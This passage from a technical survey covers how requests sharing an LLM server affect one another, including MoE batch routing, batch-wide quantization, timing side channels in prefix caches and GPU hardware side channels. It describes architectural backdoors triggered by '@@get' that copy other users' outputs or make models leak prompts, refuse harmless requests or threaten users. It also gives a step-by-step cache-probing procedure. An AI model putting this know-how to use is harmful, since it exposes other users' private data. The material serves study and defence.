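*Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes routing in three widely used model families, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, as selecting the top k experts for each token, with no capacity limit in the formula. DeepSeek-V3's developers handle popular experts by adding hardware. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* reports that they spread 256 experts over 320 GPUs during decode and use the remaining GPUs for extra copies of the busiest experts. They periodically adjust this arrangement to recent demand, for example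 every ten minutes.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a newer model, describes batch-invariant kernels for the entire computation, which keep a token's output bitwise identical in every batch. The developers also wanted these kernels for debugging and for matching training with serving, and they replaced cuBLAS and mostly gave up split-K to get them. The claim of batch invariance would be hard to reconcile with dropping tokens, because a token's output could then depend on whether other tokens in its batch had filled an expert.

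Tests by Xin and colleagues also provide some indirect evidence. In these tests, the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang were batch-invariant for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model. A tight capacity limit would probably have caused differences, though the tests used up to 32 ordinary neighbouring requests, not ones chosen to overload an expert.

A model trained with a capacity limit may be served without one. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) describes a model that drops excess tokens during training, to avoid running out of GPU memory, but has no such limit when it generates text. Some hardware still works better with fixed sizes. *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) sets a fixed input capacity for each expert on Apple's neural processors and fills unused places with padding, which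 makes up 32% to 38% of all tokens. That system runs on a personal device, where the batch usually contains no other users' requests.

Expert-choice routing has another drawback for text generation. When the layer picks the best tokens from a whole prompt, later tokens can displace earlier ones. During decoding, the later tokens don't exist yet, so the model would route the same text differently than it does when processing a prompt.

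Standard engines therefore probably don't drop tokens when running the main open-weight models. It is unclear whether closed models drop tokens, because outsiders usually can't see how the operator routes them.

Even when an MoE model drops no tokens, the text of the requests can change the shapes of its matrix multiplications. Suppose two batches each contain 64 tokens, and the router sends 4 of them to expert 3 in one batch and 20 in the other. The matrix multiplication inside that expert then has 4 rows in the first batch and 20 in the second. If the kernel's tile size or split factor depends on this number, every token in expert 3 may get different rounding, even though the two batches contain the same number of requests with the same lengths. The earlier formula for one row, y_i = G_s(x_i, W), still holds if s includes the number of tokens in each expert, which depends on what people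 write as well as how much.

Whether this happens depends on the kernel. In the engines that Xin and colleagues studied, the MoE kernel's settings come from a table and depend on the total number of tokens in the batch, not on how many go to each expert. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, all the settings in the table also gave identical results, so the choice made no difference. The effect is therefore unlikely there, but it could still occur with a kernel that tunes itself for each expert. A direct test would keep the lengths of all requests fixed and change only the words in the neighbouring ones.

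### Choosing experts for the whole batch

While the main models seem to have avoided token dropping, researchers have proposed new routing methods that mix requests deliberately. These methods address a cost that batching creates: in each decode step, the server has to fetch every expert that any token in the batch selects. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer. If tokens choose experts evenly and independently, the expected number of different experts for B tokens is

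128 · (1 − (1 − 8/128)^B)

which is 8 for one token and about 82 for 16. The server fetches about ten times as much expert data for 16 requests as for one.

Opportunistic Expert Activation, a method by Oncescu and colleagues, reduces this number in two steps. The server first assigns each token a few of its top-ranked experts, for example three, and lists every expert assigned this way across the batch. It then fills each token's remaining places from that list, following the token's own ranking, so a token can use an expert outside its top three only if that expert is in another token's top three. At a batch size of 16, this cut the time spent in MoE layers by 39% for Qwen3-30B and 15% for the larger Qwen3-235B, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

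The other requests in the batch now determine much of a request's computation. A request served alone could use only its own three experts, and the experiments include this setting as a comparison.

| Test and model | Normal routing | Three experts plus shared ones | Three experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, Qwen3-30B | 80.4% | 80.0% | 51.2% |
| AIME'24, Qwen3-235B | 85.0% | 81.4% | 17.5% |
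| LiveCodeBench (programming), Qwen3-30B | 62.1% | 61.2% | 37.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-235B | 68.5% | 63.4% | 5.7% |

The borrowed experts determine whether the model performs well or poorly, whereas rounding changed which of several plausible answers a model gave and left its average accuracy about the same. An operator could avoid the worst cases by guaranteeing more experts per token. With six per token, Qwen3-235B scored 82.8% on AIME'24 even without sharing. The operator could also switch the method off for small batches, which benefit less from it.

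Other methods can take away a token's first choice. *XShare* (2026) adds up the router scores of all tokens in the batch, selects the experts with the highest totals, and lets each token choose only from those. Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri (2026), in *BASE*, also set a fixed number of experts for the batch but rank them by the estimated harm from leaving each one out:

D_u = Σ_t w_(t,u)² ‖E_u(z_t)‖²

This sum runs over the tokens t that the router would send to expert u, and w_(t,u) is the token's weight for that expert. The term ‖E_u(z_t)‖² measures the size of the expert's output. The server can't compute it before running the expert, so a small predictor estimates it. In an example with five tokens, eight experts and a budget of three, two experts that are some token's first choice are excluded because their estimated contributions are small. The affected tokens have to use other experts.

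This creates a vulnerability similar to the one Hayes and colleagues exploited. Someone who filled a batch with tokens that depend strongly on certain experts could push out the experts another request needs. The method by Oncescu and colleagues limits this risk because it gives each token its top few experts regardless of the batch.

*Direct GPU Energy Measurements of Batch-Level Sharing in Mixture-of-Experts and Recurrent Models* (2026) extends Opportunistic Expert Activation by giving a bonus to experts that the batch used in the previous step, so that the server has to fetch fewer new ones. A request that has just finished could therefore influence the routing of the requests that remain in the batch.

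The published results for these methods come from research tests and are not evidence that public services use them. If a service did use them, batch-invariant kernels would not make its answers independent of the batch. Xin and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if each request's output is mathematically a function of its own input.

### One scale for the whole batch

Requests can also affect one another in dense models through quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values, so the software divides the range from the lowest to the highest number into 255 equal steps. Dynamic quantization measures that range while the model is running. If it measures one range for the entire batch, a single large number computed for one request makes the steps coarser for all of them.

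Suppose one request's values lie between −1 and 1.

| Range of values in the batch | Size of one step | How the software stores 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 2/255, about 0.008 | 0.298 |
| −100 to 100 | 200/255, about 0.78 | 0 |

With a neighbour whose values span −100 to 100, the first request's values between about −0.39 and 0.39 become 0. The rest become −0.78 or 0.78, leaving only three distinct values. The neighbour has the same effect whether it comes first or last in the batch. Only its extreme values matter, which limits how precisely an attacker could control the damage.

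FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format common on recent GPUs, has a milder form of the same problem. Xin and colleagues point out that an FP8 scale computed over a whole tensor (the block of numbers that an operation works on) covers all requests in the batch. Because floating-point steps are smaller near zero, another request with values up to 100 would usually shift a value of 0.3 by a few per cent rather than erase it. That is still much larger than the rounding differences between ordinary kernels. Using a separate scale for each token, or one fixed before serving starts, removes the dependence on other requests.

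Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, found batch-wide scales in many published models. They examined 1,680 ONNX files from a community collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. ONNX is a standard format that stores a model as a graph of operations. Using an automatic checker, they proved that 361 of the files keep the requests in a batch separate at the input sizes tested. They found leakage in 269 and traced it to one operation, which computes the minimum and maximum over the entire input, including the other requests.

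The remaining 1,050 files got neither result. The checker can run only if a file passes a validity test, all its sizes are fixed, the batch is identifiable, and the checker has a rule for every operation in the graph. Of the 630 files with a result, 43% leaked. This share is weak evidence about models in general, because the sample was deliberately chosen to include 8-bit versions, and about commercial services, which may not use these files or this format. Küchler and colleagues consider the leak potentially difficult to exploit.

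### Backdoors that copy between requests

Küchler and colleagues also built models that mix requests on purpose, using three kinds of architectural backdoor. An architectural backdoor is a hidden change to a model's operations, rather than its weights, that stays inactive until a secret phrase appears in a prompt.

| Backdoor | What the altered model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Get | Copies the victim's output into the attacker's place in the batch | The attacker receives the victim's answer |
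| Set | Copies the attacker's output into the victim's place | The victim receives an answer of the attacker's choice |
| Steer | Shifts the victim's internal vectors in a chosen direction | The victim's answer changes in tone or content |

In their example, a prompt beginning with "@@get" activates the first kind. The added operations read the attention keys stored for the first words of the attacker's prompt, add them up, and compare the total with a secret constant. If the two match, the model overwrites the attacker's logits with the victim's at every step. Otherwise, it writes the attacker's own logits back unchanged.

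Get and set always work once the phrase has activated them, because they only copy data. Neither reveals the victim's prompt, but steering can make the model repeat it in its answer. Küchler and colleagues trained one or two layers of a model to do this, stored the resulting change in the weights, and applied it when the secret phrase appeared. In tests on 100 texts, with the best choice of layer, Gemma-2B repeated the prompt after a fixed phrase in 88% of cases, Apertus-8B in 99%, and Qwen2-VL-2B in 100%. Without the change, the three models did so in 5% to 8% of cases. Similar changes made the models refuse harmless requests or threaten to report the user.

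These attacks require someone to alter the model before the operator starts serving it. That person could be an employee, someone at the hosting company, or someone who converts a popular model to another format and uploads the result. Küchler and colleagues regard redistributed models as the main risk, since code reviews at large AI companies may deter an insider. The attacker's request must then land in the same batch as a victim's, so the attacker can spy on whoever shares the batch but would find it hard to target a particular person.

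The tampering is easy to overlook. Together, get and set add 19 operations to Gemma-2B's graph of more than 4,000, and 8 KB to its 5.7 GB file. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the change unless a prompt happened to contain the secret phrase.

### Proving that rows stay separate

The checker that Küchler and colleagues ran on the 1,680 files looks for mixing without being given the phrase. It assigns a label to each user in the batch and tracks the labels through the model's graph. If a result carries only its own user's label at the end, no other user's input can have influenced it. This proves non-interference only within the model's graph.

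Keeping a full list of labels for every number in a large model would take too much memory. The checker keeps only the lowest and the highest label, which is enough to tell whether there is more than one. User 1's inputs start as (1, 1) and user 2's as (2, 2). Weights belong to nobody and start as (+∞, −∞). When an operation combines two numbers, the result takes the lower of the two first entries and the higher of the two second entries:

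(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

Multiplying one of user 1's numbers by a weight gives a number labeled (1, 1), so it still belongs to user 1. Matrix multiplication also keeps the label (1, 1), because every sum for user 1 combines only that user's numbers with weights. A batch-wide maximum combines numbers from both users, so its label is (1, 2), and every number the model rescales with it gets the same label. Later operations can't undo this, because the first entry never increases and the second never decreases.

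The get backdoor fails the check for the same reason. Its copying operation can write user 2's logits into user 1's place, so that result carries both labels even when the phrase is absent. Checking the slowest models took less than 30 minutes on an ordinary server without a GPU, and an operator needs to run the check only once per model version.

A failed check doesn't always mean information leaks. If a model added user 2's number to user 1's result and then subtracted it, the number would not affect the result in exact arithmetic, but the labels would still show a mixture. A successful check is more conclusive, although it depends on several assumptions.

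The checker's result covers only the input sizes it tried. A backdoor could stay inactive until a prompt has a certain length, so an operator would have to check every size the server uses. The current version of the checker also requires sizes that don't depend on the data. This would exclude MoE implementations that build a group of tokens for each expert, because the size of each group changes with the text.

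The proof assumes that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, that the server returns each result to the right user, and that the handling of the KV cache outside the graph doesn't leak data. It doesn't cover rounding, timing or other side channels. The graph specifies a matrix multiplication but not the order in which the GPU adds the terms, so even if a model passes the check, the wording of its answer can still change when the batch size changes.

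## What response times reveal about other users' requests

A server's response times can reveal information about other users' requests even when the model keeps every request's rows separate. Most research on this concerns prefix caching, the reuse of stored keys and values for prompts with the same opening.

### Why a repeated opening is faster

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one user asks "Imagine you are an IT expert and tell me how to install Windows", and another asks the same about Linux. The prompts differ only in the last word, so the engine can reuse the keys and values it stored for all the earlier words. If the second prompt had begun with a different word, the engine could have reused nothing, because a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it.

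vLLM looks up stored text in blocks, by default of 16 tokens. It gives each block a hash, a short code that it computes from the block's tokens and the code of the block before:

h_0 = H(tokens of block 0), h_j = H(h_(j−1), tokens of block j)

Two blocks therefore get the same code only if the texts match from the beginning through the end of those blocks, barring rare coincidences. SGLang stores the texts in a tree and can match them token by token.

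A match lets the engine skip most of the prefill, so the first token arrives sooner. Addagada (2026) measured this in *Governing the KV Cache* for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on an A100. With an opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the opening wasn't cached and 32.8 when it was. With 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7. The effect also appeared in an engine other than vLLM, on an Apple computer, where the first token took 1,861 milliseconds without the cache and 173 with it for an opening of 781 tokens.

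### Testing a guess

Suppose an observer has a copy of a confidential report and wants to know whether anyone else on the server has recently asked the model about it. The report is 2,119 tokens long, people paste it at the start of their prompts, and the server behaves like Addagada's. Three requests are enough:

1. The observer changes the first word of the report and sends the altered text. Nothing in the cache matches, so the first token takes about 150 milliseconds.
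2. The observer sends the altered text again. The first request left it in the cache, so the first token now takes about 33 milliseconds.
3. The observer sends the real report. If the first token takes about 33 milliseconds, someone else sent the report recently. If it takes about 150, either nobody did or the engine has already discarded it.

The observer doesn't learn who sent the report or what they asked about it. The third step works only once, because it leaves the report in the cache, so any further test would be fast whether or not anyone else had sent it. To test again, the observer has to wait until the engine discards the entry. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists how long commercial services keep entries, from 5 minutes at Anthropic to hours or days at DeepSeek. The test also requires a service that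 shares entries between customers. Outside audits have checked whether several companies do this.

Recovering a text that the attacker doesn't have is much harder. With blocks of 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 152,000, Addagada counts about 10⁸³ possible blocks, and a guess matches only if all 16 tokens are right. If the engine matches single tokens instead, the attacker can find the 16 tokens one at a time, in at most 16 × 152,000, or about 2.4 million, guesses. Using a language model to rank the likely next tokens reduces the number much further.

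Forms and templates make requests easier to guess, even when blocks are large. If an application always sends "Show transactions for account" followed by a number, the attacker has to guess only the number. An eight-digit number has 10⁸ possibilities, but an attacker checking whether one particular account came up needs only one request.

That single request may not give a clear result, though, because a short field changes the response time very little. The known part of the template is already in the cache, so only the block containing the number affects the time. If prefill time is proportional to length, Addagada's figures imply that 16 tokens take about 0.9 milliseconds, compared with 117 milliseconds for the whole report. Addagada also read the times from the server's own counters, whereas a remote observer would have to detect a difference of 0.9 milliseconds despite variations in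 network delay.

### Three attacks

PROMPTPEEK, the attack by Wu and colleagues, relies on the order in which answers start, so it doesn't need to measure such small differences. SGLang's "longest prefix match" scheduling rule first serves the waiting requests with the most text already in the cache. An attacker who knows that a prompt begins "Imagine you are an" can send several continuations at once, such as "IT" and "actor". The one that matches the victim's prompt moves to the front of the queue, and its answer starts first. The attacker then adds the confirmed token to the known text and repeats these steps.

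Wu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could recover other users' prompts, using Llama2-13B on one A100 and simulated users. An attacker who knew a prompt's template recovered all or part of the user's input, with an average success rate of 99%. An attacker who knew the user's input recovered the template in 98% of cases, and one with no background knowledge succeeded in 95%. In one case, the attacker found a person's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests. According to Chu, Shen and colleagues, an attacker usually needs 148 to 306 requests per token.

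The attacker in these tests was an ordinary customer who knew the scheduling and eviction rules and the tokenizer, and whose requests went to the same GPU as the victim's. The attack also requires the victim's text to stay in memory long enough. According to the summary in Abu Bakar (2026), *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, the recovered texts became shorter above roughly 200 simultaneous users because the engine discarded cache entries sooner.

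*The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, by Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), describes an attack that directly uses the time to the first token. Abu Bakar reports that its classifier identified 99% of cache hits and misclassified 0.3% of misses as hits. Chu, Shen and colleagues report that the attack had an average success rate of 89%, at about 113 requests per token. The attack recovers text one token at a time, so it needs a cache that matches single tokens. Addagada notes that newer versions of vLLM no longer allow one-token blocks.

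*InputSnatch*, by Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024), fills in the unknown fields of a known template. Addagada reports that the attack found the disease in 62% of medical prompts but the symptom description in only 13.5%, under realistic limits on time and number of requests. *InputSnatch* also attacks semantic caches, which return a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. It recovered 43% to 100% of queries from these caches, depending on the area of law.

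These success rates measure different things, as Addagada points out, so they don't show which attack is strongest. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran versions of the last two attacks on one serving engine, SGLang. They also used that engine to run OptiLeak, a newer attack that reads the order of answers, as PROMPTPEEK does. The table gives the share of targets each attack recovered from an undefended server with up to 10,000 guesses.

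| Model | Early Bird (one token out of 467) | InputSnatch (a name and a medical condition, 500 of each) | OptiLeak (one token in a prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 14 billion parameters | 92.4% | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 33.4% | 34.2% | 81.8% |
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion | 6.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% |

The two attacks that measure durations depend heavily on the size of the model. A small model processes a prompt so quickly that a cache hit saves almost no time, and the difference can't be distinguished from noise. The attack that uses the order of answers works on all three models, because the scheduler changes a request's place in the queue for even a one-token match. The server processed one request at a time in these tests, which gives the attacker the clearest signal.

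### The signal on a busy server

In a September 2026 study, Abu Bakar tested how much other users' traffic obscures the timing signal. The main server ran an 8-billion-parameter model in vLLM on an NVIDIA GB10, a small machine with one GPU. Real users sent it requests throughout the experiment, and Abu Bakar could not control that traffic. Abu Bakar timed pairs of requests, one sent before its opening was in the cache and one sent after, and added artificial traffic from up to eight programs called workers.

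The study measures the signal's strength as Cohen's d, the difference between the average times for misses and hits divided by their typical spread. With no added workers, d was 0.78. It fell to 0.21 with two workers, 0.14 with four and 0.08 with eight. The first drop is far larger than chance would explain, but the later ones aren't statistically significant. The cached request was faster in 79% of pairs with no added workers and in 63% with two.

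A larger experiment of 120 runs varied how much of the time the added traffic overlapped with the test requests. It also calculated how often a majority vote over several pairs would be right. If p is the chance that one pair is in the expected order, a vote over an odd number k of pairs succeeds with probability

Σ_(i>k/2) C(k,i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(k−i)

where C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the k pairs.

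| Overlap with added traffic | Chance that a random miss is slower than a random hit | One pair correct | Vote over nine pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 69.5% | 89.5% |
| 61% | 53.1% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| 99.5% | 57.4% | 58.4% | 69.9% |

Random guessing would score 50% in every column, so at 61% overlap, nine measurements hardly help. The last column may also overstate a real attacker's accuracy because it assumes nine independent measurements. The attacker's first request normally puts the guess in the cache, which makes the next eight measurements uninformative.

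The signal was weakest at medium load and partly recovered when the added traffic was almost continuous. Abu Bakar suspected that real traffic had changed during the two-and-a-half-hour experiment, so repeated three conditions in rotation. The order stayed the same, with d at 0.25 without added traffic, 0.03 at the 40% setting and 0.07 at 100%.

Abu Bakar hypothesizes that this happens because bursts of traffic often change the scheduler's state between the two requests of a pair, while constant traffic delays both about equally. In support of this, variation in the number of simultaneous requests correlated more strongly with d (−0.42) than the amount of overlap did (−0.11). But these correlations were measured from outside the engine, and nobody recorded what the scheduler or the real users were doing.

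The drop also appeared when vLLM ran across two machines, with d falling from 3.42 to 0.51 with four workers. Two tests with SGLang showed no significant change, though that server was sharing its GPU with other work even in the quiet condition. All the tests measured durations, so they are more relevant to attacks like *Early Bird* than to PROMPTPEEK, which needs a queue that the scheduler can reorder.

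An operator can't rely on busy hours for protection, because an attacker can wait for a quiet one. The study still gives a reason to doubt success rates measured on idle test servers, including those in the table of attacks above.

### Separate caches and selective sharing

The simplest defence is to give each user a separate cache. A request can then match only text from the same user, so the speed of an answer no longer shows whether another user sent the same opening. Users still get faster answers when they repeat their own text, for example in a long conversation.

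How much separate caches delay responses depends on how much text different users have in common. Chu, Shen and colleagues found that users could reuse 9% of the cached material from others in one collection of conversations and 63% in a collection of task prompts. Separate caches increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for Llama-2-13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% for Llama-2-70B. Yan and Zhang measured an increase of 44% to 46% for their 14-billion-parameter model.

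Selective sharing tries to avoid most of this overhead by separating only sensitive text. SafeKV, the system by Chu, Shen and colleagues, marks every new block as private and checks it in the background. It first applies fixed rules to detect patterns such as telephone numbers, then uses a small language model for cases the rules can't settle and a large model for those still in doubt. If a block passes, the system lets everyone use it. A monitor makes the block private again if its use suddenly resembles probing.

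SafeKV reduces the extra delay by up to 40.58% compared with full separation and raises throughput by up to 2.66 times. Its weak point is classification, because private text misclassified as harmless is as exposed as before. When Yan and Zhang tested SafeKV against the *Early Bird* attack, the attack succeeded 2.0% of the time on the smallest model, compared with 0.5% for separate caches. Abu Bakar, citing the February 2026 revision of the SafeKV paper, puts SafeKV's average rate of successful defence above 94%.

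### Binding entries to the user

KVGov, Addagada's system, separates users through the block codes. The server derives a secret number σ from the identity of the authenticated user and includes it in the first code:

h_0 = H(σ, tokens of block 0)

Every later code depends on the first, so two users who send the same text get different codes for all their blocks. An attacker can't work out another user's σ without the server's secret key. Computing σ adds about 1.3 microseconds to a request. vLLM already has an option to add a number like this, called a salt.

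Like other forms of separation, this prevents users from sharing even harmless text, such as the instructions an application puts before every prompt. Addagada therefore proposes adding the salt σ only at the block where users' prompts begin to differ. He estimates from the A100 timings that the server would keep 93% of the benefit of full sharing with 2,000 tokens of common instructions and 119 private ones, and 63% with 1,500 common tokens. vLLM's option doesn't yet allow a salt in the middle of a text.

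The proposal protects what users write, but people can still test guesses about the common instructions. That may matter because Addagada says such instructions often contain confidential company policy. The proposal also fails if someone sets the boundary too late and a private block falls on the shared side.

Addagada tested KVGov only in simulation, where the attacks always succeeded without it and never with it. Both results follow from how the simulation defines a match, as he acknowledges, so the case for KVGov depends on the argument about the codes. That argument doesn't apply to semantic caches, because they match similar questions, and adding a secret number doesn't make the questions less similar.

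Some operators may already have this protection by accident. If an application puts a user or request number at the start of each prompt, the first blocks differ, so no later blocks can match. If the number doesn't appear until token 1,990, the first 124 blocks can still match.

### Making hits look like misses

Mirage, the system by Yan and Zhang, keeps one shared cache and delays some answers so that a hit looks like a miss. For each sensitive opening, it counts how many different continuations a user has tried. The first gets an answer at normal speed, but a second one soon afterwards triggers the delay for that user and that opening. The count falls over time, so the delay triggered by two quick attempts ends after about 138 seconds without activity.

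While the delay is active, Mirage releases the first token after

max(t, Q)

where t is the time the server actually took and Q is a little above the 97th percentile of recent times for misses. The system estimates Q from the length of the prompt and the current load. Hits and almost all misses then reach the user at about the same moment. Mirage holds back every later token by the same amount, because delaying only the first would release the others in a telltale burst. The GPU meanwhile works on other requests at full speed.

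With Mirage on, none of the attacks in the earlier table recovered more than 0.4% of its targets. A stronger test gave a classifier the timing of a whole 16-token answer, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mirage reduced the classifier's score for the Llama model from 0.99 to 0.56. For the 14-billion-parameter model, classifiers of this kind still scored between 0.56 and 0.63, so a faint signal remains.

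With the defence on, a first request about a sensitive text took 150 milliseconds on the Llama model, compared with 149 without any defence. During an attack, the same request took 418 milliseconds. The rule applies regardless of intent, so a doctor who quickly asks two different questions about one patient's record would presumably trigger the delay as well.

The undelayed first attempt is a more serious weakness, because an attacker who wants to confirm one specific guess needs only one attempt. Yan and Zhang argue that one guess can't reveal a secret with many possible values, which is true when the attacker is trying to recover unknown text. Mirage can delay the first request too, but then every user of a sensitive text has to wait about 417 milliseconds.

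When a server batches requests, an attacker can send many guesses together and see which answer starts first. To hide this order, Mirage collects the answers to guesses about the same opening, waits for a short pause and releases them in random order. Yan and Zhang report that this still hid the match when the server ran up to 16 requests at once. In a separate test under the same setting, with 24 requests arriving per second, the Llama server completed about 1.6 times as many requests with Mirage as with separate caches, and as many as with no defence. Mirage delayed only 5% of the traffic in that test.

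### Delay without a secret

Other users can also slow a request down without anyone learning anything from it. Users who make the model write endlessly may cause less delay than might be expected. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested this on vLLM with Qwen3-8B, a 48 GB GPU and a batch size of 16. They used hostile requests from LoopLLM, a method for writing prompts that get a model stuck repeating itself. Even when these requests made up 50% to 75% of the traffic, ordinary users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token.

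Continuous batching explains the small effect, because a request that never ends takes up only one place in the batch. As long as the server has spare capacity and memory, Wang and colleagues calculate that one hostile request adds on average no more than

(time to process its prompt) / (batch size)

to another user's wait. The length of its answer doesn't appear in the formula.

The length does affect the tokens that follow. Time per output token rose by about 5 milliseconds, or 7%. Because each step reads every request's cache, it takes approximately

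a · F / (memory bandwidth) + b

where F is the number of tokens in the caches of all running requests, a the bytes stored per token, and b the time for everything else. When Wang and colleagues timed the individual kernels, the attention kernel slowed down steadily as the caches grew, while kernels such as RMSNorm took the same time throughout. This agrees with the nearly equal delays that Chang and colleagues measured for each long text they added to a batch.

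The protection ends when memory runs out. By default vLLM serves requests in order of arrival, so if the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, every request behind it waits too. The engine also loses time if it has to discard caches and recompute them. In the main experiments of the same paper, where memory filled up, the same LoopLLM prompts raised the average wait for Qwen3-8B from 0.15 to 1.80 seconds. Wang and colleagues also designed an attack to keep memory just at its limit. It raised the average wait to 11 seconds for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.13 to 98 seconds for Gemma3-12B.

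Those results come from one GPU with default settings and no limit on each customer's memory use. Spreading the model over four GPUs greatly reduced the delays, and using eight made the attack ineffective. Limiting each customer's memory or using a scheduler that lets small requests go ahead would also weaken it.

The attack also depends on knowing how full the server's memory is. A customer can estimate this from the gaps between their own tokens, because each step slows down as the caches fill. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to make this estimate, using a copy of the target system, and its estimates closely tracked the true values. Separate caches wouldn't prevent this, since they all still share one memory. The gaps reveal the total load but not the words in anyone's request.

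### Customers and eavesdroppers

The observers so far were all customers who timed their own requests. A network eavesdropper sends nothing to the server and instead watches someone else's encrypted connection, where packet sizes and the gaps between packets are still visible. *Whisper Leak*, for example, infers the topic of a conversation from these patterns.

Such an attack would work even if the victim had the whole server to themselves, so separate caches do nothing to stop it. Mirage doesn't help much either, because it is designed to leave the gaps between tokens unchanged. Making all packets the same size would hide token lengths from an eavesdropper, but another customer could still time the cache.

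## Hardware side channels between programs

A customer who times a model's answers measures differences of milliseconds, and the network adds noise to those measurements. Someone who rents part of the same machine can run a program that times single memory reads, which take less than a microsecond. That program doesn't have to send the model any requests, and separate prefix caches don't stop it.

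A program can learn about its neighbours from their effect on shared hardware. When the effect is unintended, it is a side channel. When two programs use it on purpose, one to send and one to receive, it is a covert channel. Both only let a program observe its neighbours, whereas some programs can change a neighbour's data by flipping bits in shared memory. Researchers often build a covert channel first, because they control both ends and can count the errors. A fast covert channel shows that the hardware can carry information between programs, but a program that isn't trying to send anything usually produces a much weaker signal.

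### Ways to share a GPU

With time-slicing, the GPU runs one program at a time and switches between them. Each program has all the cores during its turn. It also has its own address space, so it can't directly read another program's memory, but what it leaves in the caches can affect how fast the next program runs.

Several programs can also run at the same time, for example through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service. They still have separate address spaces, but they compete for cores, cache and memory bandwidth.

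NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is the strictest of the three modes. It divides one GPU into as many as seven hardware partitions, which NVIDIA calls instances. Each partition gets its own cores, part of the L2 cache, memory controllers and memory, according to *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The smallest partition of an A100 has a seventh of the cores and 5 GB of memory.

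MIG partitions on an A100 still share the last of the GPU's three levels of translation lookaside buffer (TLB). Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the hardware translates into physical ones. A TLB keeps recent translations so that the hardware doesn't have to look them up again in memory.

| Mode | What each program has to itself | What programs still share |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Its address space, and the cores during its turn | Caches and TLBs from one turn to the next, the driver, the host |
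| Concurrent processes | Its address space | Cores, L2 cache, TLBs, memory bandwidth, the driver, the host |
| MIG | Its address space, cores, part of the L2 cache, part of the memory | The last-level TLB, often the driver, the host |
| Separate GPUs | Everything on the GPU | Links between GPUs, often the driver, the host |

### How a program measures its neighbours

The simplest measurement uses contention. If two programs send data over the same link, each may have to wait for the other. A program can record when the link was busy by repeatedly sending blocks of the same size and timing each one. The timings show how much traffic there was, but not which data the other program used.

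Prime-and-probe is more precise. A cache consists of many small sets, and the data at a given address can go into only one of them. Suppose a set has room for four items. The observer fills the set by reading four of its own items that belong there, then waits. If another program reads something that belongs in the same set, the hardware discards one of the observer's items to make room. When the observer reads its four items again, one of them takes longer. The delay shows that the other program used that set, but it doesn't reveal the program's data or which address it read, because thousands of addresses can belong to one set.

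In flush-and-reload, the observer removes an item from the cache and later times how long it takes to read the item back. A fast read means the other program used it in the meantime. The technique reveals the exact address the other program used, but works only if both programs have access to the same physical memory. Such sharing is common for software libraries, because operating systems keep one read-only copy of each library for all the programs that use it.

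### Caches and links between GPUs

*Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) showed that programs can affect each other this way even from different GPUs, using a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs. NVLink, a fast connection between GPUs, lets a program on one GPU use memory on another. Dutta and colleagues found that data from a GPU's memory goes into that GPU's own L2 cache, even when a different GPU reads it. A program on one GPU could therefore fill part of another GPU's cache without running anything there. Read times ranged from about 250 clock cycles for data in the local cache to over 850 for data in the other GPU's main memory, so a program could easily distinguish hits from misses in another GPU's cache.

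The observer needed only an ordinary user account and the ability to use memory on the victim's GPU. It identified the application running there and the number of neurons in one layer of a small neural network. The P100 dates from 2016 and has no MIG, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. A provider can prevent the attack by not letting customers use memory on one another's GPUs.

The link itself also leaks information. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studied the same kind of server and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. It found two separate leaks, and most of its main figures apply to only one of them.

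The first leak is contention. Their covert channel reached 70.59 kilobits per second with 4.78% errors, and it required both programs to send data over the same NVLink connection inside the same virtual machine. The second comes from performance counters, which GPUs provide so that developers can tune their programs. Some NVLink counters include all traffic on the link, whoever sent it. By reading them, a program could identify which of 18 applications was running on another GPU, with an F1 score of 97.8%. (F1 combines missed and false identifications, and 100% is perfect.)

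Only the counters leaked information between virtual machines. On Google Cloud, Zhang and colleagues gave each virtual machine its own GPUs and left the NVLink connection between them unused. The attacker couldn't slow the victim's traffic, so timing revealed nothing, but the counters on the attacker's side still changed with what the victim was doing. The attacker used them to identify which 3D character the victim was rendering, with an F1 score of over 88%. NVIDIA had already released a driver that can restrict these counters to administrators, but cloud customers can choose their own driver version. The attacker installed an older one, and the victim didn't have to change anything. A reliable fix therefore has to be made where customers can't undo it.

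### What MIG leaves shared

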